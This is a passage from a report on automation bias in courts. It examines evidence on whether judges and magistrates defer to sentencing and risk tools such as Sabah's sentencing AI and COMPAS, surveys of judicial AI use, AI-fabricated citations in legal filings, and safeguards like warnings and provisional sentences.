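Some places report much higher agreement than Dane County. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2012) reported that commissioners at another court in the state had overridden fewer than 10% of a pretrial tool's recommendations. The presiding felony judge said the court had considered its approach sound if commissioners and judges followed it 85% of the time, and he was pleased that they had done better than that.

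We can't tell whether these commissioners deferred without knowing how often they would have made the same decisions anyway. If a tool was built to reproduce a court's existing policy, officials could agree with it very often even though it had almost no influence on them.

A senior judge was treating agreement as a measure of success, which is more worrying. A new commissioner who knows that the court counts overrides and hopes for fewer has a reason to follow a doubtful recommendation. This fear of blame, described earlier, would most affect people at the start of their careers. Another judge at the court, Watts, complained that lawyers on both sides were often unprepared, so commissioners may not have heard many arguments for overriding the tool.

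Officials also reportedly agree very often with the ratings of two Spanish systems. RisCanvi rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia pose, for example when staff decide whether to grant them leave. Police use VioGén to assess the danger to people who report violence by a partner or former partner. If officials accept nearly every rating, that looks much closer to what Ismail fears than anything in Dane County does.

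But agreement is especially hard to interpret here because the staff supply many of the judgments that go into the ratings. A prison psychologist who has recorded that somebody is impulsive and hostile will probably expect a high rating before the software calculates one. If the psychologist then agrees with the rating, that may show only that the software combined the psychologist's own opinions sensibly. Neither system recommends a punishment, so even a large effect would be indirect evidence about sentencing.

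### Does this evidence rule out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" and should calm fears of automation bias, particularly among lawyers. That is a fair summary of American studies of risk instruments. Hanson rejected about a quarter of the recommendations he saw, and the tool did not significantly increase his errors. Virginia's judges followed their tool less over time. Most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode their algorithm when they would have done better to follow it.

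Frequent overrides don't rule out over-reliance, however, because a judge could reject 30% of recommendations, mostly good ones, and follow all the bad ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues provide more relevant evidence in a separate analysis of cases where the tool recommended cash bail. If Hanson had been over-relying on the tool, he should have correctly rejected fewer of those recommendations when he could see them, but the researchers found no significant change. This is a reasonable test, but it covered only one commissioner.

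The review calls for more research that follows judges over time and examines how they differ. Those differences matter here because an average can hide a large effect on the group Ismail was talking about. Suppose a court has 100 magistrates with equal caseloads, 10 of them newly appointed. A tool increases the rate at which the new magistrates match its recommendations by 40 percentage points, and the rate for everyone else by two. The average effect is (10 × 40 + 90 × 2) / 100 = 5.8 points, almost the same as in Dane County. A researcher who reported only the average would call the influence modest, which would be true for 90 of the magistrates but not for the 10 new ones or the defendants who came before them.

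Bail results may understate the effect on sentences, because a recommendation too weak to change whether a judge requires cash bail can still add a month or two to a prison term. Magistrates are also less likely than bail judges to find out that they were wrong.

Courts in Sabah and Sarawak could run a trial like Dane County's. Their case system could calculate a recommendation for every case but show it only when the case number is even, and researchers could then compare how much seeing it changes the sentences of new and experienced magistrates. The trial would need many more cases than the 1,891 from Dane County's first year. If newcomers had heard half of those, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would have been about eight percentage points. Reducing it to five would take nearly 5,000 cases, and more if individual magistrates varied widely. The trial would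 also need dozens of new magistrates, so that one unusually trusting or stubborn magistrate could not skew the result.

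## What judges say and do when interviewed or observed

Jason Hanson told the Dane County researchers why he paid less attention to the tool's recommendation than to its scores. His decisions alone couldn't have shown this, because decision data can show that a judge departed from a recommendation but not whether the judge disagreed with it, misunderstood it or never saw it. A court would need to respond differently in each case.

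Interviews are much worse at detecting deference. A magistrate who defers without noticing, like most of the junior lawyers in the dice experiment, will honestly tell an interviewer that they use their own judgment, and one who has noticed may be embarrassed to admit it. Interviews therefore probably make judges look more independent than they are.

### Judges who ignored a sentencing tool

In July 2020, courts across Pennsylvania began using a risk assessment instrument at sentencing. It adds up points for factors such as age, gender and previous convictions, but the judge never sees the total. If the risk is low or high, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information", which is a recommendation to order a background report on the defendant. That report might help the judge find an alternative to prison. If the risk is in between, the form shows "NA".

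For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal judges in five Pennsylvania counties, as well as three probation officers and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it ever affecting their decision to order a report. Five called it "useless" or "worthless".

One reason was that judges already had settled habits about when to order reports. Nearly half didn't find the reports helpful. A report could also take 60 days or longer, which might keep a low-risk defendant in jail while the court waited. Distrust of algorithms played little part. Several judges didn't know where on the form the recommendation appeared. One judge phoned their supervising judge during the interview because they didn't believe the county had such a tool. In a court file, this judge's decisions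 would have looked like independent overrides.

The judges' account is credible because it fits the sentencing commission's own figures, which showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. This agreement matters because Pruss has campaigned against such technology and acknowledges that her position shaped her interactions with interviewees. She approached 86 judges and interviewed 15. Some declined because they knew nothing about the tool, so neglect of it may be even more common than the interviews suggest.

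But two words on a crowded form are easy to ignore, especially when they don't recommend a sentence. With few exceptions, the same judges said they complied with the state's sentencing guidelines, which do recommend a sentence length. Virginia's judges also followed guidelines more closely than risk scores. The Pennsylvania interviews are therefore good evidence that judges can ignore a tool they find useless, but weak evidence that a magistrate would ignore a recommended sentence of nine months.

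Many of the judges thought that younger, less experienced colleagues might get more out of the tool than they did. We can't tell from the interviews whether that is true, because only about four of the 15 had been judges for five years or less, and nobody who gave an age was under 40. The judges' view of juniors may also partly reflect a high opinion of themselves. Nine volunteered that judges don't like being told what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them, and seven said their own sentencing was better than other judges'.

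### Resistance, selective use and uncritical trust

Pruss also describes earlier fieldwork by Angèle Christin, published in 2017, on prosecutors and judges who used a pretrial risk tool. These prosecutors and judges worried that the tool would limit their discretion and let managers monitor their performance. Los Angeles police officers studied by Sarah Brayne had the same concerns about the technology they used. Across the two studies, people resisted by stalling or by manipulating the data to make the system useless. Resistance was strongest where managers could also use the software to monitor staff.

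The people Christin and Brayne studied reacted to monitoring by working around the software, which complicates the earlier argument that fear of blame makes people follow recommendations. A first-year magistrate, who needs senior judges' approval, may find that harder to do than an established prosecutor. Manipulated data also make agreement rates harder to interpret. In Sabah the magistrate enters the defendant's details and could in principle adjust them until the tool recommended the sentence the magistrate wanted. The sentence would then match the recommendation because the magistrate had influenced the tool.

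The judges Sino Esthappan interviewed for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* cited recommendations selectively. If Malaysian magistrates did the same, the defendant would still have a grievance, but it would differ from Ismail's because the tool would not have changed the sentence.

Defence lawyers describe judges as much more trusting. In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), public defenders talk about challenging forensic software, including programs that interpret DNA evidence. Several felt judges had failed to examine whether the software was reliable. They blamed judges' existing faith in technology, their trust in the police and forensic scientists, and their difficulty with statistics.

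Public defenders can notice deference that a judge would miss or not admit, but they also have clients to defend and may best remember the challenges they lost. DNA analysis is also outside a judge's expertise, while sentencing is supposed to be within it. An experienced judge may feel entitled to reject a recommended sentence but not to question a DNA result, while a new magistrate who has never sentenced a drug offender might not feel entitled to do either.

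### Senior judges in the United Kingdom

In 2025, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held three focus groups with a total of 12 British judges for *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*. Five sat on the Supreme Court, one on the Court of Appeal, five on the High Court and one in a county court. They talked mostly about AI they might use in future, so their answers show what they would accept rather than how they behave when given a recommendation.

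The judges thought AI could help with sentencing by analysing the background and precedents and then recommending a sentence. One judge said of most sentencing for minor offences that "having a human involved is negative", because individual judges let their own preferences affect the result. The judges thought AI could also help with small claims, routine administration and summaries of long documents, if it became reliable enough.

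They were much less willing to delegate decisions about taking children into care or about which witness is telling the truth. One contrasted a £500 dispute over a second-hand car with sending somebody to prison, and struggled to see a role for AI in deciding the latter. Moinol's case has features of both, since his offence was minor but he went to prison.

One participating judge worried about "really quite junior judges using it to generate model answers", and said that those who did this all the time wouldn't acquire the skills they needed to question the answers. This is close to Ismail's warning, but comes from a judge with no client to defend. The concern is about failing to acquire skills rather than obeying a superior, and the judge did not report a case in which a junior had followed bad advice.

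The Supreme Court justices described working habits that would protect them from deferring to AI. One said that a judicial assistant might analyse the cases or prepare a chronology, but the judge would then read the cases and documents themselves. Judges in busier courts have less time for this. Another participant wanted AI to read the paperwork and provide "a short summary and suggestion of what the right answer is", which would save 10% of their time. But the judge would then see an answer before forming their own, and the anchoring experiments suggest that this would influence them.

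One judge suggested a randomised trial in which half the judges would have AI assistance, to see whether fewer of those judges' decisions were appealed. Others doubted that such a trial could ever produce enough data. A more basic problem, as with the Malaysian appeals, is that appeals could fall because lawyers had become more deferential rather than because decisions had improved.

### Asking Malaysian magistrates

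In June 2025, the University of Sydney announced the study closest to Ismail's warning. Azrini Wahidin leads it, with Lemuria Carter, also of Sydney, and Haezreena Hamid of the University of Malaya. They want to know how Malaysian judges, magistrates and other court personnel perceive the sentencing tools, whether they trust them, and whether they feel the tools enhance or undermine their discretion. The announcement gives no results.

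Answers to these questions would partly fill the gap in the Malaysian evidence, but they wouldn't measure deference, because a magistrate can trust a tool without following it much, as Hanson did. Magistrates may also be reluctant to criticise software that their superiors introduced.

Interviewers could learn more by asking each magistrate to describe the last recommendation they rejected and how they knew it was wrong. An experienced magistrate might remember a comparable case, while a newcomer might struggle to think of an example. The researchers could then check the answers against the case records, and ask defence lawyers who appeared before the same magistrates what they had seen.

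### How many judges use AI, and how many have training

Surveys reach more people than interviews, but most of the available figures are about chatbots and research software rather than sentencing tools. UNESCO (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 44% of "judicial operators" had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisations had issued guidelines or provided training on AI. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, says the survey covered 96 countries and that 73% of respondents wanted mandatory regulation. The figures suggest that many people in courts started using AI without guidance from their organisations, but they don't show whether those people believed its answers.

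More detailed and recent figures come from the United States. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by researchers at Northwestern University and a federal judge. They surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Of those who replied, 62% had used at least one AI tool in their work, and 22% did so daily or weekly. In a National Center for State Courts survey, described in Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, every participant used generative AI, but those judges were chosen because they were early adopters.

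Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Of the 110 judges who answered a question about how they used AI, only five said they used it to inform decisions and two said they used it to make them. If those answers are accurate, few federal judges were using AI directly in their decisions, although a research tool can still influence a decision by leaving out an important case.

The answers may not be accurate, though. Of the 56 judges who ticked "I don't use AI in my work", 15 had just said that they used a particular AI tool in their work, three of them every week. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that this could be an oversight or reflect how seldom most of the 15 used it. Judges would find it much harder to report how far a recommendation had changed a sentence than to report whether they use AI.

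The survey also compares types of judge, leaving aside the appeal judges, only six of whom replied:

| Type of judge | Replied | Use AI at work daily or weekly | Attended AI training | Optimistic about AI in courts | Concerned about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistrate | 32 of 177 | 21.9% | 40.0% | 46.7% | 30.0% |
| Bankruptcy | 31 of 92 | 32.2% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| District | 43 of 182 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 40.5% | 47.6% |

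Magistrate judges, who rank below district judges in the federal system, used AI more often than district judges and were more optimistic about it. However, the gap in regular use was eight percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points, so it could be due to chance. Lower-ranking judges aren't necessarily less experienced, and a judge who uses AI often may be better at spotting its mistakes.

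Across all types, 39% of judges said the court administration had offered them training on AI, and about three quarters of those had attended. The other 61% said they had been offered none or weren't sure. One in four judges had no official policy on how the people working for them could use AI.

Law clerks are often recent graduates, and they do much of a judge's research. Judges said that others used AI for legal research in 40% of their chambers, while 30% of judges used it themselves. Some didn't know what their clerks were doing. A senior judge who never uses a chatbot can therefore still depend on a junior to check its output. One judge described a clerk who researched and wrote a memo herself, then asked an AI out of curiosity to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the AI cited were fake, but the judge still had the clerk's sound memo to work from.

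## Lawyers who do not contest, and reported cases of unchecked AI output

Ismail told Chandran that many lawyers would not challenge a sentence the AI had recommended. There seems to be no published count of how often lawyers challenge these sentences. Even if Ismail is right, a lawyer who doesn't object hasn't necessarily deferred to the AI. Lawyers may lack something they need to challenge the sentence, or may think that objecting would hurt the client.

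### What a lawyer needs in order to object

A lawyer can't contest a recommendation without knowing it exists. Ismail knew because Kakayun opened the program in front of him. A judge or clerk who consults a chatbot in private is much harder to detect. Interim guidance sent to American federal courts in July 2025 suggests only that users consider whether to disclose AI use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* (2025).

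The lawyer also needs to see what the court entered and how the tool calculated the sentence from it. If the magistrate types 0.7 grams instead of 0.07, anyone looking at the screen can point out the error. A single recommendation would not show that the tool had added two months because the defendant is unemployed, but a lawyer with access to the program could check by entering the same defendant with and without a job and comparing the results. Malaysian lawyers had no such access in June 2022.

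Lawyers may also lack the time to contest a recommendation. Moinol's lawyer had to respond on the spot. Officials said the tool saves an hour of reading, but a defence lawyer who wants to show that nine months is out of line with past sentences still has to spend that hour finding and reading cases.

Any competent criminal lawyer can argue that a sentence is too long, but arguing that five years of past cases are too few to support the recommendation requires some knowledge of statistics and probably an expert witness. Ismail represented Moinol free of charge, and few people would pay an expert to dispute nine months.

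An appeal also needs a legal ground, and the magistrate's use of software may not be one. The High Court upheld Sukerdi's sentence, for example, without deciding whether the tool had influenced it.

Even a lawyer who has all of this may sensibly choose not to contest a recommendation. Suppose a client will serve six months and an appeal takes five months to reach a judge. A client who waits in prison can save at most one month by winning, and risks a longer sentence if the court has the power to increase it. Or suppose the prosecutor wants 18 months and the tool recommends nine. The defence lawyer then has good reason to welcome the recommendation, and doing so should not be counted as automation bias.

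Courts could estimate how often lawyers fail to contest recommendations because they lack time or information. They could give some lawyers the recommendation a week early, along with its inputs and comparable cases. If those lawyers challenged harsh recommendations much more often than the others, the others probably lacked the time or information to do so. If they didn't, bias would be a more likely explanation, and the comparison with unaided sentences suggested earlier could test it.

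### Guilty pleas and defendants without lawyers

After a guilty plea, the sentence is the main issue left to argue, but the plea can make it awkward to contest. Moinol heard the recommended nine months and then had to say whether he maintained his plea. A defendant who maintains the plea seems to have accepted the recommended sentence, while withdrawing it means facing a trial and perhaps a longer sentence. Where lawyers negotiate sentences, as they often do in Virginia, a recommendation can shape the deal before the case reaches court, and neither side will then contest what it has agreed to.

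Ismail was talking about defendants who have lawyers. A defendant without one is unlikely to know whether nine months is normal for a trace of methamphetamine, let alone how to appeal. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that people who represent themselves are turning to AI, often because they can't get a lawyer. A defendant could use a chatbot to dispute the court's software, and if the chatbot invents a precedent, the magistrate will have less reason to listen.

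### The challenge to a secret method in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis was better equipped than most defendants to bring a challenge, but he still lost. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

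A background report for the judge included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis high risk on all three scales: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The judge cited these ratings, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He imposed consecutive sentences totalling 11 years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He could see his COMPAS scores, but the developer, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed each factor. He argued that he therefore could not check whether the scores were accurate. He also argued that the scores described groups of offenders rather than him, and that they improperly took account of gender. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with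 people from Wisconsin.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments without a dissent. On secrecy, the court reasoned that Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his past. He could correct any wrong answers and argue that other information made the scores inaccurate. This is a poor substitute for knowing the method, because Loomis could check whether he had been arrested 12 times but couldn't argue that the program gave arrests too much weight.

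The justices thought that letting the score decide a sentence might violate the defendant's right to individual treatment, but that a judge could consider the score alongside other factors. They accepted the score's use of gender because it made predictions more accurate, and added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender. In Wisconsin, a defendant who claims that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

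But the court also barred judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison an offender or how severe the sentence should be. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. A judge who considers a score must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

Every background report with a COMPAS assessment must now list these limits and warn the judge in writing that the developer keeps the method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The warnings also had to say that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population and that its purpose was to help the corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, not judges with sentencing.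 The court expected officials to update the warnings as research progressed.

Two justices wrote separate opinions about problems the ruling left open. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of the tool had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet the majority had refused a brief from Northpointe. A defence lawyer with 20 minutes and no expert is unlikely to understand the tool better than the state's highest court did.

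Roggensack's distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because someone has to find out which of the two the judge did. The sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may well have been right, since Loomis had a long record and his own lawyer conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But most of the junior lawyers who rolled dice in the German experiment also said that the number hadn't affected them. A judge's sincere denial is therefore weak evidence, but a defendant will rarely have stronger evidence to rebut it.

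The Loomis ruling doesn't bind Malaysian courts, and its limits on COMPAS would suit the Sabah tool poorly. The justices barred judges from using COMPAS to set the severity of a sentence because it predicts reoffending, while sentences also serve retribution and deterrence. The Sabah tool is designed to recommend severity, and it draws on past sentences, which presumably reflected all of those purposes. Loomis's complaint about secrecy applies to both tools.

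### Grounds for a challenge in English law

English courts can review whether a public body reached a decision lawfully, even when they cannot decide whether the decision was right. This table lists the grounds for review that Kazim and Tomlinson apply to automation bias, with analogies from sentencing. Two of them, fettered discretion and overlooked facts, came up earlier.

| Ground | How automation bias could create it | A similar mistake in sentencing |
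|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a relevant consideration | The official acts on the system's prompt and leaves out other factors | The magistrate imposes the recommended term and disregards a threat against the defendant |
| Considering something irrelevant, or getting a fact wrong | The official uses the output for a decision it was not meant to support | The magistrate treats a risk score as a measure of blame |
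| Fettering discretion | The official follows the prompt without reflection | The magistrate imposes 10 months whenever the tool recommends it |
| Failing to make enough inquiries | The official relies on the prompt instead of learning the facts | The magistrate never asks why the defendant had the drugs |

In the case they cite on fettering, *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a minister refused permission to dig for gravel because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court held that he had in effect let his colleague decide. The legal objection is much the same if the decision is left to a program that "acts like a senior judge".

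It is easier to prove that a decision-maker overlooked a fact than that staff relied too heavily on a computer system. Kazim and Tomlinson give a harder example, in which a system ranks cases by risk and everyone with a high-risk rating gets an adverse decision. To prove that the staff had become too dependent on the ratings, the claimant would probably need data on many decisions. Officials rarely admit to doing whatever the computer says, and the habit may develop gradually without anyone noticing.

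Governments may not collect such data in enough detail, or may not publish it. A defence lawyer also has too little data, since one client's file shows only one recommendation and one sentence. Lawyers who often appear before the same magistrate could pool their cases, but they would still need to know how that magistrate sentenced without the tool.

### Lawyers who file invented cases

Other evidence comes from lawyers who chose to use AI and did not check its output. Language models sometimes invent court cases with plausible names and quotations. Hicks recounts that in 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers for filing a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. This is a commission error. Over-reliance is easier to establish here than in sentencing because a lawyer can look up whether a case exists.

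In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales dealt with two such incidents together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In one, a barrister cited cases that didn't exist while she was still in training, though she denied using a chatbot to find them. In the other, a solicitor relied on legal research by his own client, who had used AI. The solicitor trusted his client's work without checking it, which is different from trusting AI directly.

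Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, has kept a worldwide database of these incidents since April 2025. It contained 2,334 cases in November 2026, when Robert interviewed him for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). He had logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Some of it could also be because he has not yet found all the recent decisions.

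Lawyers are a minority in the database. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, including 885 about people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 207 in all of 2025 to 361 in 2026 by that date. Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected British incidents. Of its first 100 entries, 64 fall into a category made up mainly of people without lawyers, and 18 involve lawyers or their firms (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

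None of these figures is an error rate, as Lee and Vaquill point out. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he doesn't track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings. If American lawyers filed 100,000 documents with the help of AI in the period that produced those 361 entries, about one in 280 led to an entry, but if they filed 10 million, it was about one in 28,000. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think "there are that many cases, all things considered".

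We also can't tell from the lists whether juniors are worse at checking. Hicks cites a summer 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are law students working temporarily at firms, said they used AI at work. If nearly all juniors use AI, we would expect many of them among the offenders even if they checked as carefully as everybody else. Charlotin's database records whether an incident involved a lawyer, but Vaquill's description of its columns includes none for years of experience.

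The reports include senior lawyers as well as junior ones. GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами* summarises an investigation by The Guardian, which found at least 25 cases of invented material in England and Wales in 2026. In one, a junior lawyer cited a fictitious judgment in a £16 million dispute between oil companies. In another, an acting senior Crown prosecutor cited a fictitious case.

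The same investigation found that a police officer had used Microsoft Copilot to write a victim's personal statement. The victim's former husband had threatened her and her children with a knife, and the officer asked Copilot for something harsh and emotional that would move the judge. A judge could find such a statement persuasive without knowing that AI had written it, and the defence would have no obvious reason to question it.

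Inventing a case is also very different from recommending a sentence. Lawyers may skip the check because they assume that a chatbot looks cases up, as a search engine would, whereas a magistrate who sees "nine months" knows that it is a proposal. However, a wrong sentence is harder to detect than a fake case, which an opponent can expose by searching for it. No search will show that nine months should have been six. The incidents are good evidence that some legal professionals skip an easy check even when their reputation depends on it. They make it more plausible that some magistrates would skip a harder one, but can't be used to estimate how many.

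### Two American rulings with invented material

Judges have also issued opinions containing AI errors. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey released an opinion in a lawsuit by investors against the company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers wrote to him about errors in it. Grassley (2025), a letter from the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, lists their complaints that the opinion attributed quotes to the defendants that they denied making, quoted words that weren't in the decisions it cited, and misstated the outcomes of other cases.

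On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Bloomberg Law reported that his order referred to parties, allegations and quotes that had nothing to do with the case. The defendants asked him to clarify the order, and he replaced it three days after issuing it.

Both judges explained what had happened in letters to the head of the federal courts' administration. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His ban on generative AI had been oral, and he has since put it in writing. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the case.

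In both courts, a junior member of staff introduced the AI material. But both judges wrote that an early draft had gone onto the public record without the usual checks, and neither explained who put it there or whether he had read it first. Some sentences in the two letters are almost identical, so the judges' accounts are not entirely independent. Both judges also had an interest in describing the failure as a filing mistake. Grassley later told the Senate that it didn't matter whether an intern or a clerk had caused the errors, because judges are responsible for the orders that carry their names.

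These rulings fit part of Ismail's warning. In each, an inexperienced person used AI output that was wrong, and nobody senior caught it before publication. But neither the intern nor the clerk was deciding the case, and neither letter suggests that the AI recommended who should win. Wingate maintained that the errors didn't affect his core legal reasoning or his judgment. The cases are better evidence that a court can publish unchecked AI output than that a judge will defer to an AI recommendation.

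Both cases also show how much courts depend on lawyers to object. The errors came to light because lawyers defending a company in one case and a state law in the other read the rulings closely and complained. They presumably had the time and money to do so, while an unpaid lawyer on a minor drug case has much less of both.

Judge Neals strengthened his review system, and Judge Wingate now requires a second law clerk to check every draft independently and attach printed copies of all the cases it cites. Those measures should catch an invented case, but a clerk could verify every citation and still miss reasoning that leads to the wrong result.

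### AI drafting tools on trial in California

Two large Californian courts are testing software that drafts orders and research memos for judges. CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation, reported in May 2026 that the Los Angeles County Superior Court had begun a pilot in February under a contract worth about $314,000. Riverside County was testing the same product for $10,000. The developer, Learned Hand, combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The company said it tests the product for bias and accuracy, but it had not published the results.

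So far the courts have used the tool mainly in civil cases. In Riverside, staff lawyers use it to prepare memos that help judges make decisions. Judges in both counties already rely on memos from these lawyers, so a fair test would compare AI drafts with human ones, which can also be wrong and influence a judge.

The Los Angeles contract includes a plan to test the tool in criminal cases. The test would cover motions to suppress evidence, which determine what the prosecution can use at trial, and requests for relief from people already convicted. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, called this his "greatest concern", because a mistake could send the wrong person to prison or let a guilty one go. The public defenders share his concern, though the two sides seldom have the same worries about criminal procedure.

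At a lunch in March, two judges who lead the court's criminal branch told colleagues that the tool might one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge convictions or sentences they believe were affected by racial bias. A judge who was there said the software could draft a tentative decision on whether to reject a petition or let it proceed. That judge feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis", which describes anchoring. The court has since said that the contract permits this use but that no such work has begun.

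Prisoners file these petitions directly, and the court appoints a lawyer only if it finds the petition has merit. The AI would therefore produce its draft when the petitioner is least able to contest it. The petitioner might not know about the draft, because both courts' policies require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document. If a judge edited one paragraph of a draft rejection, the court might not have to disclose that AI was used.

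A court spokesperson told CalMatters that Los Angeles tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, and that any real use is months or years away. The contract also allows tests on live cases. Testing on old motions could show how often the tool reaches the same result as a judge who never saw its draft, the baseline most field studies lack. It can't show how judges respond to a draft, because the judges had already ruled.

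## Safeguards and whether they work

Malaysian officials have relied mainly on magistrates' freedom to reject the recommendation, but Ismail thinks young magistrates won't use it. A useful safeguard makes people reject more of the wrong recommendations while still following most of the right ones. Few recent studies have looked for one, and BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* says earlier attempts had limited or mixed success.

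### Warnings

A warning is easy to add and should make the reader check the advice more carefully. In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings that Wisconsin's Supreme Court required after Loomis's appeal. They recruited 878 Americans with jury experience and used 50 past cases with a record of whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

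The warnings changed people's estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. People also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the paper, the results were essentially the same when the researchers put the warnings into plain language and added that the predictions were not very accurate. Feedback and payment for correct answers had a small, weakly significant effect. When the researchers also added strong graphical warnings, people followed the advice less, but they mostly rejected it when it was closer to the truth.

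Bail was a yes-or-no decision, so the experiment may understate how much a warning would change a prison term. If a warning slightly lowers a magistrate's estimate of the right sentence, the term can fall by a month. But nothing in the results suggests that this change would make the sentence more accurate.

A warning that appears on every case can't help a magistrate identify which recommendations to doubt. Suppose a tool recommends either prison or a fine and is right in 80 of 100 cases. A magistrate who follows 90% of its correct recommendations and 90% of its wrong ones gets 74 cases right (72 by following correct recommendations and two by rejecting wrong ones). If a warning cuts both rates to 70%, the magistrate gets only 62 right.

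Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, found more encouraging results in three experiments. In the first, 175 students judged whether images of fictitious tissue contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on 10 of 60 images, always of the same type. Students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made fewer mistakes on those images than students who had read nothing about its accuracy, but only in the second half of the task.

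Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. Their first experiment supports this only weakly, because students who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct did not differ significantly from those who read that 20% were wrong. In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes after the researchers switched it off. The third experiment added a group who worked without AI throughout, and people with both the AI and the warning still made more errors than that group.

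The students could check the advice by looking at the image again, but a magistrate can't check a recommended sentence of nine months that way. A warning will therefore probably help less in court unless it comes with a practical way to check the recommendation.

People can also follow bad advice despite having a realistic view of how reliable its source is. The students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy later estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%. The students in Skitka's flight simulator underestimated their aid's accuracy, estimating that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were, but they still followed most of the incorrect ones.

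### Choosing a sentence before seeing the recommendation

Courts could programme the software to hide its recommendation until the magistrate has entered a provisional sentence and the main mitigating facts. This would make the magistrate form an independent view first, and the court could then calculate the weight of advice in each case.

Agudo's experiments suggest that recording a provisional sentence before seeing the recommendation would help magistrates form a sound view more than it would help them keep it. The court could therefore also ask them to explain any move from the provisional sentence towards the recommendation. An explanation such as "the comparable cases show that I underestimated the usual sentence" could be adequate, but citing the recommendation alone would not be.

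The time added depends on how much work each provisional sentence requires. At two minutes each, provisional sentences would add 80 minutes to an afternoon with 40 defendants, the most the Dane County commissioner usually saw. If magistrates have to read past cases first, the tool no longer saves the hour of reading that officials advertised. A court could save time by requiring a provisional sentence in every case during a magistrate's first year and in a random fifth of cases afterwards. That would also give newcomers the practice they might otherwise miss.

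A magistrate who has seen the tool recommend nine or 10 months for dozens of similar cases can still type "nine" as a first estimate without thinking about the defendant. The record would show that estimate as independent, even though it came from the tool.

### Accountability

People who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to check it. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability as a remedy for automation bias with two groups of people and, as the title indicates, reported some success. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an automated aid in a simulated combat task. Students with a 60% reliable aid made more identification errors than those with an 80% reliable aid, but this difference disappeared among students whom the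 researchers held accountable.

In *Automation Bias*, a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making professional pilots accountable had, by contrast, no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, regardless of what the researchers had told them. But the researchers made that comparison after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

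Magistrates are probably more like the pilots than the students because they already answer for their work, so another reminder that they are accountable may add little. Accountability could also increase deference if the court reviews only departures from the recommendation, because a magistrate who expects criticism may follow bad advice for the "reputational cover" that Albright (2023) describes.

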